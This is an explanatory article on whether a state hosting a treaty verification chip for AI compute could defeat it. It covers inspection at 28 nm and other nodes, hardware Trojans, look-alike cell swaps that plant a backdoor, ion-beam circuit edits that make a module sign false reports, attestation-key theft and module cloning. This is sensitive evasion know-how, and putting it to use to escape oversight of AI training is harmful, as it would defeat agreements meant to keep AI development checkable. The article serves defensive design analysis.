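# Larger transistors and physical tampering: can the state hosting a treaty verification chip defeat it?

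## Why would rival states put a verification chip on an old manufacturing process?

A verification chip is a small processor that measures what AI hardware is doing and reports the result to a verifier, which could be a rival state or an international body. Researchers have proposed such chips for international agreements under which states would limit how they train or use large AI models. Each chip would sit in a data centre belonging to the monitored state, the host. The host has the strongest reason to interfere with the chip, and would have physical possession of it throughout its working life.

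Rival states would need a chip because inspectors cannot examine a processor and find out what it has computed. They can measure how far a state has enriched its uranium, but "computations do not leave physical traces" (AI Frontiers, *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*). A processor that trained a forbidden model last month looks the same today as one that ran weather forecasts. Satellites cannot reveal the difference either. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, notes that an outside observer can estimate the scale of a data centre but not what its general-purpose hardware has been computing. Something therefore has to record the computation as it runs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes monitoring devices attached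 to AI chips among the approaches that states could combine, but warns that many of the technologies involved do not exist yet or have never faced a serious attempt to break them.

### A module that signs its reports

One possible verification module is a small circuit board that plugs into a server beside an AI accelerator, the specialised processor on which developers train and run large models. The design follows a proposal in *Part II* of Petrie and Aarne's (2025) study of "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", which calls the chip on such a board a guarantee processor. The module monitors the accelerator through measurements such as its power use, and perhaps through samples of its memory. At intervals it checks the measurements against the agreed rules, then signs a short report and sends it to the verifier. The host's models and data stay in the building.

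The module computes a signature from the text of its report and its attestation key, a long secret number that only this module holds. The verifier recorded a matching public number before delivery, and anyone who has it can check that the signature and report belong together. If the host changes one digit of the report, the check fails. To stop the host from replaying an earlier, accurate report, the verifier can send a fresh random number each time and require the module to include it in what it signs. Harack and colleagues describe a related check, the liveness ping, in which the verifier sends a challenge every few seconds and the hardware must answer, so the host has little chance to modify the hardware unnoticed. They add the condition that the host must not have copied the key.

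A valid signature proves that whatever signed the report had the key, but not that the measurements were right or that the key is still inside the chip that left the factory. Both of those depend on the physical state of the module.

Petrie and Aarne argue that a verification chip can be much easier to audit than an accelerator because it can be smaller and simpler, speed matters less, and its designers could publish the plans without giving away trade secrets. But they would also like it to be powerful enough to double-check the work of one of the 192 processing units on Nvidia's Blackwell accelerator. A chip that only reads a power sensor and signs a few numbers needs a tiny fraction of that performance, and the case for an old manufacturing process is strongest for this simpler kind of chip.

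### Transistors, wires and the name "28 nm"

A transistor is a switch in the surface of a piece of silicon. A voltage on its control electrode, the gate, lets current pass between two regions of silicon that contain added traces of other elements, called dopants. Groups of these switches make up the chip's logic and memory. The wires that connect them run above the silicon in a stack of metal layers, separated by insulation and joined by vertical plugs where a signal has to pass between them. The lowest layers hold the finest wires, which join neighbouring transistors, while the upper layers hold coarser wires that carry power and long-distance signals. A 28 nm chip commonly has up to about ten metal layers. The manufacturer prints each layer from a pattern, so the finished design is in effect a very large file of polygons, and an inspector would compare the chip with that file.

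A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology. Its name, in nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), once roughly matched a real dimension on the chip. Each new name was about 0.7 times the last, because multiplying every length by 0.7 halves the area of a circuit (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5), and the industry kept this sequence going after the dimensions stopped following it. On a typical 28 nm chip, the tightest wires are about 90 nm apart, measured from centre to centre, and neighbouring gates are a little under 120 nm apart. On a 5 nm chip, the tightest wires are about 30 nm apart. The older wiring is therefore about three times as coarse, although 28 is nearly six times 5. What a microscope can resolve and where a needle can land depend on these spacings, not on the node's name.

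The label is still a fair guide to who can make the chip. Gao, Yockey and Chertouh (2025), in a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, classify production at 28 nm or larger as "legacy". Engineers also call these nodes "mature".

### The case for a mature node

One reason is that many more manufacturers can make chips on an old process. According to If Anyone Builds It's *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, most AI chips use versions of a 5 nm process from the Taiwanese company TSMC and probably come from only two or three plants, and only the Dutch firm ASML builds the extreme-ultraviolet printing machines that advanced chips require. The Council for Science and Technology (CST), which advises the British government, puts the price of a new plant at about $20 billion. A state that cannot make advanced chips would have to get an advanced verification chip from one that can,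 quite possibly a rival or a rival's ally. China can already make 28 nm chips, which need no extreme-ultraviolet machine, and Gao and colleagues find that American sanctions have not undermined its legacy production. The United States and China could each build the same published design at home, or send observers to each other's plants.

Observers would also meet less resistance at a plant that uses an old process. Harack and colleagues doubt that joint oversight of advanced production is politically feasible, because firms such as TSMC and Nvidia owe their lead partly to secrets that observers might learn. A process that competitors have run for more than a decade has fewer secrets to protect. *Part III* of the series on hardware-enabled guarantees (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests how oversight could work: representatives of each bloc on site, machines that will print only the agreed design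 unless an international official authorises a change, and detailed imaging of a random sample of the finished chips.

The rest of the case concerns that last step, checking a chip after it is made. Ordinary buyers already face this problem on a smaller scale. In bunniestudios' *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates*, the hardware engineer Andrew Huang complains that vendors of security chips give users no way to inspect them, so a buyer cannot tell a real chip from a fake. States would have far more at stake, and Harack and colleagues give the fullest account of why newer chips make the problem worse.

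They argue that nobody knows how to image all of a leading-edge chip, with its tens of billions of transistors and dozens of layers, without destroying it. A laboratory may be able to photograph each layer with a scanning microscope, removing it to reach the next, but this destroys the chip being inspected. Nor does anyone know how to prove that two chips are identical, so a clean result on dozens of samples does not guarantee that the chip in the data centre is clean. These problems arise only above some level of miniaturisation and complexity. Inspectors can reliably image simpler chips with larger transistors, but these chips perform worse, and the loss would be greatest in AI accelerators and the hardware that links them. The designers of a verification scheme must therefore either find a way for rivals to build advanced chips together or keep advanced chips outside the trust boundary,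 the set of components that must behave correctly for the scheme to work.

The running example takes the second approach. The accelerator can be as advanced and opaque as the host likes, while the small module beside it uses old technology that everyone can examine.

The argument that an older node makes a chip easier to inspect is persuasive, but it is much less persuasive about how much easier. Harack and colleagues name no node at which inspection starts to fail. Their example of a chip that can be imaged is a Pentium processor, a 1990s design with a few million transistors and features of several hundred nanometres. They claim that reliable imaging is possible for single-layer chips at much larger nodes, but a 28 nm chip has more than one layer and its features are not especially large. They also list the practical limits of inspection as a subject for future work. If inspecting a 28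 nm chip also means destroying it, the older node makes each sample cheaper and easier to read, but nobody will have looked inside the chip that is installed. Only measurements on real chips can settle how much the older node helps.

### The maker and the host

Two different adversaries might want to corrupt the module. The first is the maker, meaning anyone who handles it before delivery: the designer, the plant or the firm that packages the silicon. A maker can insert a hardware Trojan, a malicious change built into the chip. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, survey attacks from design through manufacturing and conclude that no single countermeasure gives enough protection. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, highlight three attacks from that survey. An outside supplier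 can sell the designer a ready-made circuit block that contains a hidden Trojan. A plant can alter the dopants in a few transistors, which changes how they behave but leaves the wiring as drawn. Someone at the packaging stage can swap the piece of silicon for another. No software patch can repair any of these after delivery, and Cankaya and colleagues give this as a reason to design a monitoring device in which no processor needs the trust of both sides.

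The host acts later, tampering with a chip that was sound when it arrived, for example by touching the wires with fine needles, cutting and rejoining them with an ion beam, or disrupting the circuit with a precisely timed laser pulse. Work on secure chips outside arms control makes the same division. Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains* treats protection against people in the supply chain and protection of the finished chip against physical and remote attackers as separate jobs. For treaties, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists two likely key difficulties, designing and checking a secure processor and designing a tamper-proof enclosure, which correspond fairly closely to the two adversaries. Baker and colleagues say that heavy hardware security is most necessary when the hardware both comes from untrusted suppliers and runs under the monitored state's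 control. A verification chip can easily meet both conditions.

Petrie and Aarne warn that a country subject to verification might also help design the hardware and plant a weakness to exploit later, such as an enclosure that gives way to a particular kind of laser attack. The host faces a risk too, because a chip from a rival's plant could leak the host's secrets or sabotage its accelerators. The host therefore has its own reason to cut open a few samples, which is part of why a chip that every party can inspect appeals to both sides.

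The two adversaries differ most in timing. A maker has to get the Trojan past every later inspection, while the host starts work after the factory inspection is over. Even a thorough factory inspection can only establish the chip's condition on the day it left, so the verifier has to inspect it again to learn what has happened since. Between inspections, the host has almost unlimited time and privacy, at least for study. It can practise on spare modules in a laboratory for years before it touches one in service. Petrie and Aarne expect that a state could put hundreds of people with specialised expertise on this work, though random inspections, foreign intelligence and tamper-evident packaging would constrain the effort.

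Coarse features should make it harder for the maker to hide a Trojan, because a microscope resolves more of the chip and there are fewer hiding places. But they may also make it easier for the host to tamper with the chip, since wires far enough apart for an inspector to distinguish may be far enough apart to probe with a needle or cut with an ion beam. Inspectors and attackers would even use some of the same equipment. Petrie and Aarne list several attacks on their own proposal, including using failure-analysis tools to image the chip and then make a targeted change, such as resetting the counter that records how much computing the accelerator has done. Inspection also requires a reference design, and a published design shows the host how the chip is laid out. Baker and colleagues note that openness lets outsiders test a mechanism and trust it, but may also help the monitored state find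 ways to deceive it.

### What the host could want

To defeat the chip, the host has to get what it wants while the verifier goes on believing the chip's reports. Smashing the module would gain the host nothing, since the verifier would notice. Petrie and Aarne class a state under verification as a covert adversary, meaning one that cheats only if it expects to escape detection. A state willing to break the agreement openly has no need to fool a chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 proposed mechanisms, concludes that governance hardware should aim for the kind of tamper evidence nuclear inspectors rely on and need not be impossible to break.

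The host would benefit most directly from a false report with a genuine signature. It might alter the circuit that counts operations, or disrupt the chip as it compares a measurement with a limit. It might also leave the chip intact and manipulate what it measures. Petrie and Aarne concede that a sophisticated actor may be able to fake the data that a plug-in device reads from an accelerator's memory, and that an add-on module is easier to separate from its accelerator than built-in circuitry would be. No choice of manufacturing process prevents the host from wiring an intact chip to an idle accelerator, where it will correctly report no activity.

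The host can also defeat a monitoring module by making it stop reporting, provided the failure looks normal. Data-centre hardware fails often. Cankaya and colleagues cite Meta's training of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia accelerators, which was interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or nearly eight times a day. So a module that goes offline for an afternoon, or that the host returns as faulty, need not arouse suspicion. But the host would have to limit these failures, because inspectors are likely to visit a cluster whose monitors break much more often than its other parts.

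A stolen attestation key is more useful to the host than either. The host can use it on an ordinary computer to sign false reports that pass every mathematical check and to answer liveness pings. The verifier can revoke a key it knows was stolen, but a careful host will give it no reason to suspect the theft. If each module has its own key, one theft compromises only one module, and the host must repeat the work for every accelerator it wants to hide.

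Finally, the host might replace the module with its own clone, which looks right to a visiting inspector but reports what the host chooses. A mature node could also help the host here, because a state able to manufacture 28 nm chips for the treaty can presumably manufacture them for itself. But a clone without the original's key fails the first challenge the verifier sends, so the host would have to extract the key beforehand or make the switch before the verifier has recorded which public key belongs to which module.

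## How much easier is a chip with larger transistors to inspect?

Larger transistors should give an inspector clearer images to compare with the design file. But clearer images expose a malicious change only if it looks different from the original, and researchers have measured how often such changes do on real chips.

### Taking the chip apart

The sharpest images come from a scanning electron microscope, which sweeps a beam of electrons across a surface and records those that come back. It can resolve details a few nanometres across, far smaller than the spacing between wires on a 28 nm chip. But the electrons barely penetrate the material, according to the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*, so a laboratory has to destroy the chip to reach its lower layers.

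Inspectors who care mainly about the transistors can save work by photographing them from below, since they lie beneath all the wiring. A laboratory mills the chip from behind, etches away the remaining silicon and photographs the transistor layer. The images show the insulation between transistors, and bright dots where vertical plugs, called vias, connect the transistors to the lowest wires. They don't show the metal layers above.

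Inspectors can check the chip in small blocks instead of judging every transistor separately. Designers build logic from standard cells, ready-made blocks of a few transistors that each perform one small operation, such as reversing a signal. The plant supplies a library of a few hundred cell types, and the design file records which type goes where. Software can therefore divide the image into cells and check whether each one looks like the type in the file.

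### Forty planted changes

In 2023 Puschner, Moos and colleagues, in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, tested this kind of inspection on four chips, made on 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm processes. Moos had designed the chips during his doctorate, so the team had both the chips and their design files. Nobody could add a Trojan to a finished chip, so Moos altered the design files instead, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. Each mismatch between an altered file and its chip then looked like a change made by the factory. The inspectors did not know where the changes were.

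Each chip had ten changes. Four were working logic cells where the file showed filler cells, which are blanks that occupy unused space, and six were logic cells different from those in the file. The forty changes affected about one cell in 85,000. To find added cells, the software looked for vias where a filler cell should have none. To find replaced cells, it compared the image of each cell with that of another cell of the same type, and where needed it compared only the pattern of vias.

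The inspectors found all 16 added cells and 21 of the 24 replaced ones. All three misses were on the 28 nm chip. The software also flagged 517 unaltered cells, 360 of them on the 28 nm chip and 136 on the 90 nm chip. A person would have to check each of these by eye. Dust and debris caused 161 of the false alarms. On the 28 nm chip, a single speck or hair can hide a whole row of cells.

The misses at 28 nm probably reflect more than chance. If all 24 replaced cells had been equally hard to spot, all three misses would have fallen on that chip only about 1% of the time. But each chip had only six replacements, and finding all six is statistically compatible with a true miss rate of almost 40%. False alarms did not consistently fall with larger transistors, since the 90 nm chip had slightly more per cell than the 28 nm chip. The team photographed only the transistor layer, so they would have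 missed a change that only rerouted a wire higher up, whatever the node.

### Cells that look alike

A better microscope would fix the problem at 28 nm if poor images caused it, but not if different cells really do look the same. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, went back to the published images to separate these explanations. For each cell type they lined up 50 examples and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them, which removed most of the noise. They then laid pairs of cell types over each other and calculated a similarity score:

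similarity = via positions that match ÷ all via positions in the two cells combined

If two cells have 16 distinct via positions between them and 12 match, the score is 12/16, or 0.75. A score of 1 means the via patterns are identical. Dorschel and colleagues compared only cells of equal width with different functions, because a cell of another width would not fit the gap and a cell with the same function would do no harm.

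The average score was between 0.35 and 0.37 at the three larger nodes, but 0.5 at 28 nm. So the cells themselves are more alike at 28 nm, and sharper images would solve only part of the problem. The most similar pairs matter more than the average, because a competent saboteur would choose from those. Five pairs had identical patterns at 28 nm, compared with one each at 90 nm and 40 nm. The 65 nm library had none, although its closest pairs scored 0.97.

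Most of these look-alikes are logical opposites, hence the name "invisible inversions". At 90 nm, an XOR cell, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, looks the same from behind as an XNOR cell, which outputs 1 when they agree. At 28 nm, the same is true of several pairs of inverters, which reverse a signal, and buffers, which pass it on unchanged.

Dorschel and colleagues also turned their score into a detector, which flags a cell if it fits another type better than the type in the file. On the original test, the detector found every replaced cell at every node.

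| Process node | Cells on the chip | Replaced cells found by Puschner and colleagues | False alarms for replaced cells | Replaced cells found by Dorschel and colleagues | False alarms for replaced cells | Average similarity | Identical pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | over 5,000 | 0.37 | 0 |
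| 40 nm | 917,819 | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 | 0.50 | 5 |

The many false alarms at 65 nm came from bright blemishes that the software misidentified as vias. The older method produced only six false alarms on the same images, so an inspector would benefit from running both.

A perfect score on the original test does not show that every swap can be detected, because Moos picked the replacements at random and evidently none of them was a perfect look-alike. When Dorschel and colleagues simulated swaps within the identical pairs, their detector was close to useless at 90, 40 and 28 nm.

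The number of identical pairs is also a poor guide to how exposed a chip is, because some cells are used far more often than others. In the 90 nm chip, the one identical pair accounts for 8,298 cells, or 1.8% of the total. The five pairs in the 28 nm chip account for 9,631 cells, or 0.7%. In the 40 nm chip, only 31 cells belong to identical pairs. These counts depend on the circuit as well as the library, but by this measure the oldest of the four chips had the largest share of cells where a saboteur could hide a change.

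Swaps in near-identical pairs are easier to catch than swaps in identical ones. At 65 nm, the detector missed about half of the swaps in the second most similar pair. If random blemishes cause those misses, an inspector who examined five chips would overlook the same swap in all of them only about 3% of the time. Examining more chips would not help with an identical pair.

### A backdoor in two or three cells

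Dorschel and colleagues tested what a saboteur could do with such swaps by altering the layout of Ibex, an openly published processor core. Part of its logic controls which programs may use protected memory and other restricted functions. Swapping three cells in a 65 nm version, and two in a 28 nm version, gave every program access. The substitutes fitted the existing wiring exactly. On a verification chip, a backdoor like this could let ordinary software read the attestation key.

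They never manufactured the altered chips, and inferred from existing images of the same cell types that the swaps would be invisible. That inference is stronger at 28 nm than at 65 nm, because the 28 nm library has identical pairs. The backdoor is also crude, since any test program that attempted forbidden access and succeeded would reveal the change. A version activated only by a secret trigger would need many more altered cells, and the inspector has to find only one of them.

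The designer can fix this by leaving look-alike cells out of the design. The plant still has those cells in its library, so a saboteur could insert an XOR. But if the design contains neither XOR nor XNOR cells, the inserted XOR would have to replace a cell with a different via pattern, and the comparison would reveal the swap. Designers can build the same logic from other cells. When Dorschel and colleagues banned the nine cell types in the five identical 28 nm pairs, the circuit's area grew by 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. A verification chip could easily accommodate those increases, and the parties to an agreement could publish the list of banned cells along with the design.

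This removes much of the reason to choose a node older than 28 nm. The remaining pairs at 28 nm are very similar, with the tenth closest scoring 0.99, but the detector was much more reliable on them than on the identical pairs.

### Changes that leave the layout intact

Banning cells does not stop a factory from altering the doping. With the wrong dopants, a transistor can stay on or off even though its shape, vias and wires all match the design. Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, cites a 2013 paper by Becker and colleagues that proposed Trojans of this kind, and warns that electron microscopes, X-rays and infrared light would all miss them. By contrast, Flashbots' *ZTEE*, a post about trustworthy hardware, maintains that destructive inspection has caught even these changes.

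Both can be right, because the result depends on how the laboratory uses the microscope. Dorschel and colleagues point to methods that make differences in doping visible in electron images, but expect that getting images of consistent quality across a whole chip will be expensive. Larger transistors ought to help, since each doped region fills more of the image. The four-chip tests didn't include doping changes, so the size of that benefit is unknown.

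The extra expense is probably worthwhile for a verification chip, because the chip is small and the whole agreement could depend on it. Ilhan and colleagues recommend the strictest checks for the chips whose compromise would do the most damage. Without such imaging, the parties would be relying on observers in the plant or on electrical tests, which a Trojan with a rare enough trigger can pass.

### Looking inside an intact chip

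The inspection methods described so far all destroy the sample. If inspectors could see inside a chip and leave it working, they could check the actual module that goes into the data centre, and check it again a year later.

Infrared light offers a cheap way to do this. Silicon turns from opaque to transparent between about 1,000 and 1,100 nm, where ordinary camera sensors are still slightly sensitive. Huang removed the infrared filter from a digital camera, lit chips from behind and photographed the circuits through the silicon. The image is about a hundred times fainter than one in visible light, but a stronger lamp and a few seconds of exposure make up for that. The method works on a chip already soldered to a circuit board, provided the packaging leaves the chip's back bare.

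The wavelength limits how much detail the camera can resolve. Huang's sharpest images had a resolution of roughly 1.1 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), and even an ideal lens in air could not do much better than half a micrometre at this wavelength. A typical logic cell on a 28 nm chip is only 0.8 micrometres tall, so the camera cannot identify individual cells, though it can show where the memory blocks are and how large they are. If cells scale in proportion to the number in the node's name, one at 130 nm would be nearly 4 micrometres tall. The camera could then separate neighbouring cells but still could not read their vias.

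Huang proposes forcing Trojans to be bigger by adding a self-test whose result depends on the chip's internal state. A Trojan would then need extra circuitry to fake the right result, and with enough state in the test, that circuitry becomes large enough to change the infrared image. By his rough estimate, a few bits would be enough at 28 nm, and smaller nodes would need more. This is still a research proposal, and it requires the back of the chip to be bare. Flashbots note that a bare back rules out the protective meshes and coatings that designers commonly use against tampering, so the cheapest way to re-inspect a chip would leave it more exposed to the host.

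X-rays can resolve much finer detail, but only slowly. Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector for fast, lab-based nanoscale x-ray*, describe a laboratory instrument that reconstructed 160 nm wires on a 130 nm chip. Its resolution was 75 to 80 nm, while commercial machines typically resolve 300 nm to 1 micrometre. The scan took just over ten hours and covered about 1,200 cubic micrometres. At that rate, scanning one square millimetre of the same six circuit layers would take about three years, or eight months at a faster speed that they believe would have given similar quality. They also had to strip the chip down to those six layers and thin the silicon behind them to 8.6 micrometres, so this method also leaves the chip unusable.

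Finer wires are much harder to image. The number of X-ray photons needed to image a given volume rises with the inverse fourth power of the resolution, according to *A tabletop X-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging*. The narrowest wires on a 28 nm chip are about 45 nm wide, so imaging them as clearly as the 160 nm wires would take (160/45)⁴, or about 160, times as many photons. The X-ray source would also have to be smaller, and smaller sources produce fewer photons.

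A synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces extremely intense X-rays, can overcome this shortage. Scientists at the Paul Scherrer Institute moved a sample through the beam in tiny overlapping steps and had a computer reconstruct the image from the scattered X-rays, reaching a resolution of 4 nm. The sample was a fragment less than 5 micrometres across, cut from a chip. With a different arrangement for flat samples, they imaged part of a 16 nm chip at a resolution of 18.9 nm without cutting out a fragment. That image covered about 50 by 50 micrometres, but the instrument can join scans across an area of 12 by 12 millimetres, according to *LamNI*, a description of its design. In principle, it could therefore image an entire verification chip, even one made on a node considerably more advanced than 28 nm.

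Few such machines exist, and each is the size of a building. States that are monitoring one another's AI programmes could probably get time on one. Transporting the module securely is harder, because it would have to leave the data centre and come back, and someone could swap it on the way. Huang raises the same objection for ordinary buyers.

### Processors from the 1970s

Work on nuclear arms control has taken the old-chip idea much further. An inspector can confirm that an object is a real warhead by measuring its radiation, but the full measurement would reveal secrets of the design. The two sides therefore need a device that takes the measurement and displays only "pass" or "fail". The warhead's owner must trust that the device doesn't leak those secrets, and the inspector must trust that it reports the result correctly. Kütt and Glaser (2019) observe in *Vintage electronics for trusted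 radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* that about thirty years of work on more complex electronics had not produced a device that both sides would accept.

They built theirs around an Apple IIe home computer and its 6502 processor, a 1970s design with 4,237 transistors and features of about 8 micrometres. The software takes about 4,000 bytes. In laboratory tests with small radioactive sources, the device recorded about 260,000 gamma rays in two or three minutes, sorted them into 12 energy ranges and compared the totals with those of a reference object. It clearly distinguished the correct source from one with a weak extra component in all 300 measurements.

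An ordinary microscope can show every transistor at 8 micrometres, and enthusiasts have already reconstructed the processor's complete circuit from photographs. Yet Kütt and Glaser argue mainly from the processor's age, since a manufacturer in the 1970s could hardly have planted a backdoor for an inspection system that nobody had yet imagined. They left physically checking the chip, perhaps with X-rays, for later work.

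That argument does not apply to a new verification chip, because whoever makes it will know what it is for, even if the process is twenty years old. A forger could also hide finer circuitry among the large features of a vintage chip. At the density of the 28 nm chip that Puschner and colleagues examined, a square 8 micrometres on a side has room for almost a hundred modern logic cells. The inspector would have to establish that no such circuitry is present, or trace where the part came from. The warhead device also has a simpler task, since it shows its result to people standing in front of it, while a module that reports from a distance needs a secret key and the circuitry to sign with it.

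### A slope, with no clear step at 28 nm

Infrared inspection comes closest to having a sharp size threshold, because infrared light cannot resolve features much smaller than a micrometre. The cells of a 28 nm chip are already too small for it. X-ray inspection instead becomes steeply and continuously harder as features shrink.

Inspectors would mostly use electron microscopes, and with these a 28 nm chip is not much harder to inspect than a 90 nm chip. Puschner and colleagues needed about 34 hours to photograph the 90 nm chip and 36 hours for the 28 nm chip, which has three times as many cells in less than half the area. Per million cells, that is 75 hours at 90 nm and 25 hours at 28 nm. The 28 nm images were noisier, but the older node saved no microscope time because the same circuit covers more area on it.

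Similarity between cells did jump between 40 and 28 nm. Dorschel and colleagues suspect that tighter packing forces cells into more regular patterns and that the trend will continue at smaller nodes. But they had only one library per node, and the other three results show no consistent trend. For now, the choice of library seems to matter at least as much as the choice among these nodes, and a designer can test a library before committing to it.

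None of the four chips was made on a process smaller than 28 nm, so these studies don't show how much harder a 14 nm or 5 nm chip would be to inspect. As transistors shrink, the microscope would eventually limit inspection. A 130 nm chip needs pixels of about 25 nm, whereas a 14 nm chip needs pixels of about 1 nm, close to the limit of the best instruments. At two microseconds per pixel, imaging one square millimetre of a single layer takes less than an hour with 25 nm pixels and 23 days with 1 nm pixels. The same circuit would occupy less area on the 14 nm chip, which would offset part of that increase.

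Much of the advantage that Harack and colleagues attribute to old technology therefore comes from the chip's simplicity. A verification chip might need only a few million transistors, and at 28 nm a laboratory can photograph the transistor layer of such a chip in a few days. If the designers have banned look-alike cells, the laboratory can expect to find nearly any added or substituted cell in the samples it destroys. Detecting rerouted wires would also require images of the metal layers, and detecting altered doping would require the specialised methods. Using an even older process, such as 65 or 90 nm, would let the tests detect little more, and would help the host by spacing the wires two or three times as far apart.

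## Are larger wires easier to probe and rewire?

Every wire in a working chip carries a voltage, high for a 1 and low for a 0. If the host can touch the right wire, it can read the data it carries, perhaps including the attestation key, or apply a voltage to change what the chip computes. If the host can also cut and join wires, it can alter the circuit permanently. Engineers who debug new chips do all of this routinely, so the equipment is sold openly. Reaching the wire is the hard part, because the narrowest wires on a 28 nm chip are about 45 nm wide and may lie under nine other layers of metal.

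### Needles and ion beams

Microprobing, the oldest method, places a fine needle on one of the chip's wires so that electronics connected to the needle can record or override the wire's voltage. *Design Principles for Tamper-Resistant Smartcard Processors* (Kömmerling and Kuhn, 1999) describes how pirates used it to copy pay-TV cards. The needle is a tungsten hair with a tip less than 0.1 micrometres across, mounted on an arm that moves with sub-micrometre precision. Two to four needles can read a bus, a group of twenty or more parallel wires, if the chip repeats the same operation while the operator moves the needles from wire to wire.

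This was possible because most smartcard processors of the time had features of 0.5 to 1 micrometre and only two metal layers. A laser could clear the coating above a single wire, and the needle could rest on the wire. *Probing Assessment Framework and Evaluation of Antiprobing Solutions* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2019) reports that laser cutters can expose wires only on chips with features larger than 0.35 micrometres. Even a 90 nm chip is much too fine for that, so the host needs a focused ion beam at any node that a treaty is likely to consider.

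The beam consists of charged atoms, usually gallium, which knock material away where they land. If the operator releases a suitable gas near the surface, the beam deposits metal or insulation instead. An attacker can cut a narrow hole down to a buried wire, fill it with platinum and add a metal pad several micrometres across on the surface for the needle to rest on. The width of the wire therefore matters less than it seems, because only the beam has to hit the wire itself.

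Circuit edit uses the same beam to change the circuit. For example, the host might cut the verification module's "limit exceeded" wire and connect the far end to a wire that always carries a 0. The module would then sign false reports with its genuine key.

A host that only wants to read a secret can ruin the chip, provided it can explain the loss. A host that edits the module needs it to keep working, and the industry's experience suggests that it often will. When Intel first demonstrated its 486 processor in public in 1989, every chip on stage had one wire cut and another added by ion beam, and none would have worked without the change, according to *Focused Ion Beam Circuit Edit* (Livengood, Tan and colleagues, 2011). Engineers can also edit finished modules and run them in complete systems, and for many basic changes the edited modules behave essentially like the corrected product, according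 to the tutorial *An Introduction to the FIB (Focused Ion Beam)* (2025).

The operator also has to know where to cut. Service laboratories overlay the design file on a live image of the chip to guide the cut. An attacker without the file has to reconstruct the circuit from spare chips, which is inexpensive for a state. *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering, gives a Chinese price of 30 cents per logic gate, or $300,000 for a module with a million gates. If the parties publish the design for everyone to inspect, the host saves that money and some time.

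### Will the hole fit?

An ion beam can cut a deep hole only if the hole is also fairly wide. Engineers express the limit as an aspect ratio, the depth of the hole divided by its width:

narrowest hole = depth of the target ÷ aspect ratio

Kömmerling and Kuhn reported holes up to 12 times as deep as they were wide. Shi, Asadizanjani and colleagues, in *A Layout-driven Framework to Assess Vulnerability of ICs to Microprobing Attacks*, gave 8.3 as the best ratio of depth to width, and Wang and colleagues later put it at about 10. EAG Laboratories, a commercial laboratory, claimed 20 in its technical note *Single digit nm Circuit Edit* (2020). The ratio depends on the material and the gas, so these figures do not show a steady improvement. Filling the hole with metal is harder than cutting it, because the gas does not easily reach the bottom.

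The hole must miss any wire whose loss would stop the chip or, if the chip has a shield of monitored wires, set off an alarm. It therefore has to fit into the gap between two such wires, with some clearance on each side:

room for the hole = gap between wires − clearance on both sides

The following example uses round numbers rather than figures from a real process. It assumes an aspect ratio of 10, wires as wide as the gaps between them, and a clearance of one-sixth of the gap on each side.

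| | Coarse wires | Fine wires, same depth | Fine wires, depth reduced in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wire spacing, centre to centre | 300 nm | 100 nm | 100 nm |
| Gap between wires | 150 nm | 50 nm | 50 nm |
| Room for the hole | 100 nm | 33 nm | 33 nm |
| Depth of the target | 1,000 nm | 1,000 nm | 333 nm |
| Narrowest hole | 100 nm | 100 nm | 33 nm |
| Does it fit? | Just | No | Just |

If the wires move closer together and the target stays at the same depth, the hole is three times too wide. But if every length on the chip shrinks by the same factor, the hole fits as well as before, because the ratio of depth to gap is unchanged. Small wires therefore protect a chip from this attack only when the layers above the target don't shrink in proportion, or when the beam cannot make a hole that small at any depth.

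Both conditions tend to hold on newer chips. Manufacturers have added metal layers over time, which keeps the lowest wires deep. A beam also has a minimum width, in addition to a maximum aspect ratio. The smallest hole that EAG Laboratories could cut in 2020 was 100 nm across, so in the example it would fit between the coarse wires but not between the fine ones, even if the target were shallow.

Wang and colleagues applied a fuller version of this calculation to layout rules for a 32 nm and a 90 nm process. A shield on the 90 nm chip was easier to bypass, mainly because its wires were farther apart. But they warn against ranking nodes by name, because larger nodes often have thicker insulation between layers, which makes the hole deeper and therefore wider. Shields on two processes with similar features but different insulation can differ greatly in how easy they are to bypass, so the parties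 to an agreement would have to run the calculation on the process they intend to use.

The gain from a finer node is even smaller if the shield is in the top metal layer, where designers usually put it. Shi and colleagues point out that the wires there are much wider than those lower down. They also calculated that an attacker who cuts at about 68 degrees, instead of straight down, damages a strip of the shield about a tenth narrower, which makes a top layer with wide wires even easier to get past.

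### Going in through the back

The transistors lie beneath all the wiring, so an attacker who comes through the back of the chip has to get through only silicon to reach them. Livengood and colleagues date the first tool for back-side editing to 1996. By 2011 they thought it "virtually impossible" to reach transistor signals from the front of a chip with ten or more metal layers. Once a laboratory has thinned the silicon from the back, the transistors and lowest wires are only 300 to 600 nm below the surface.

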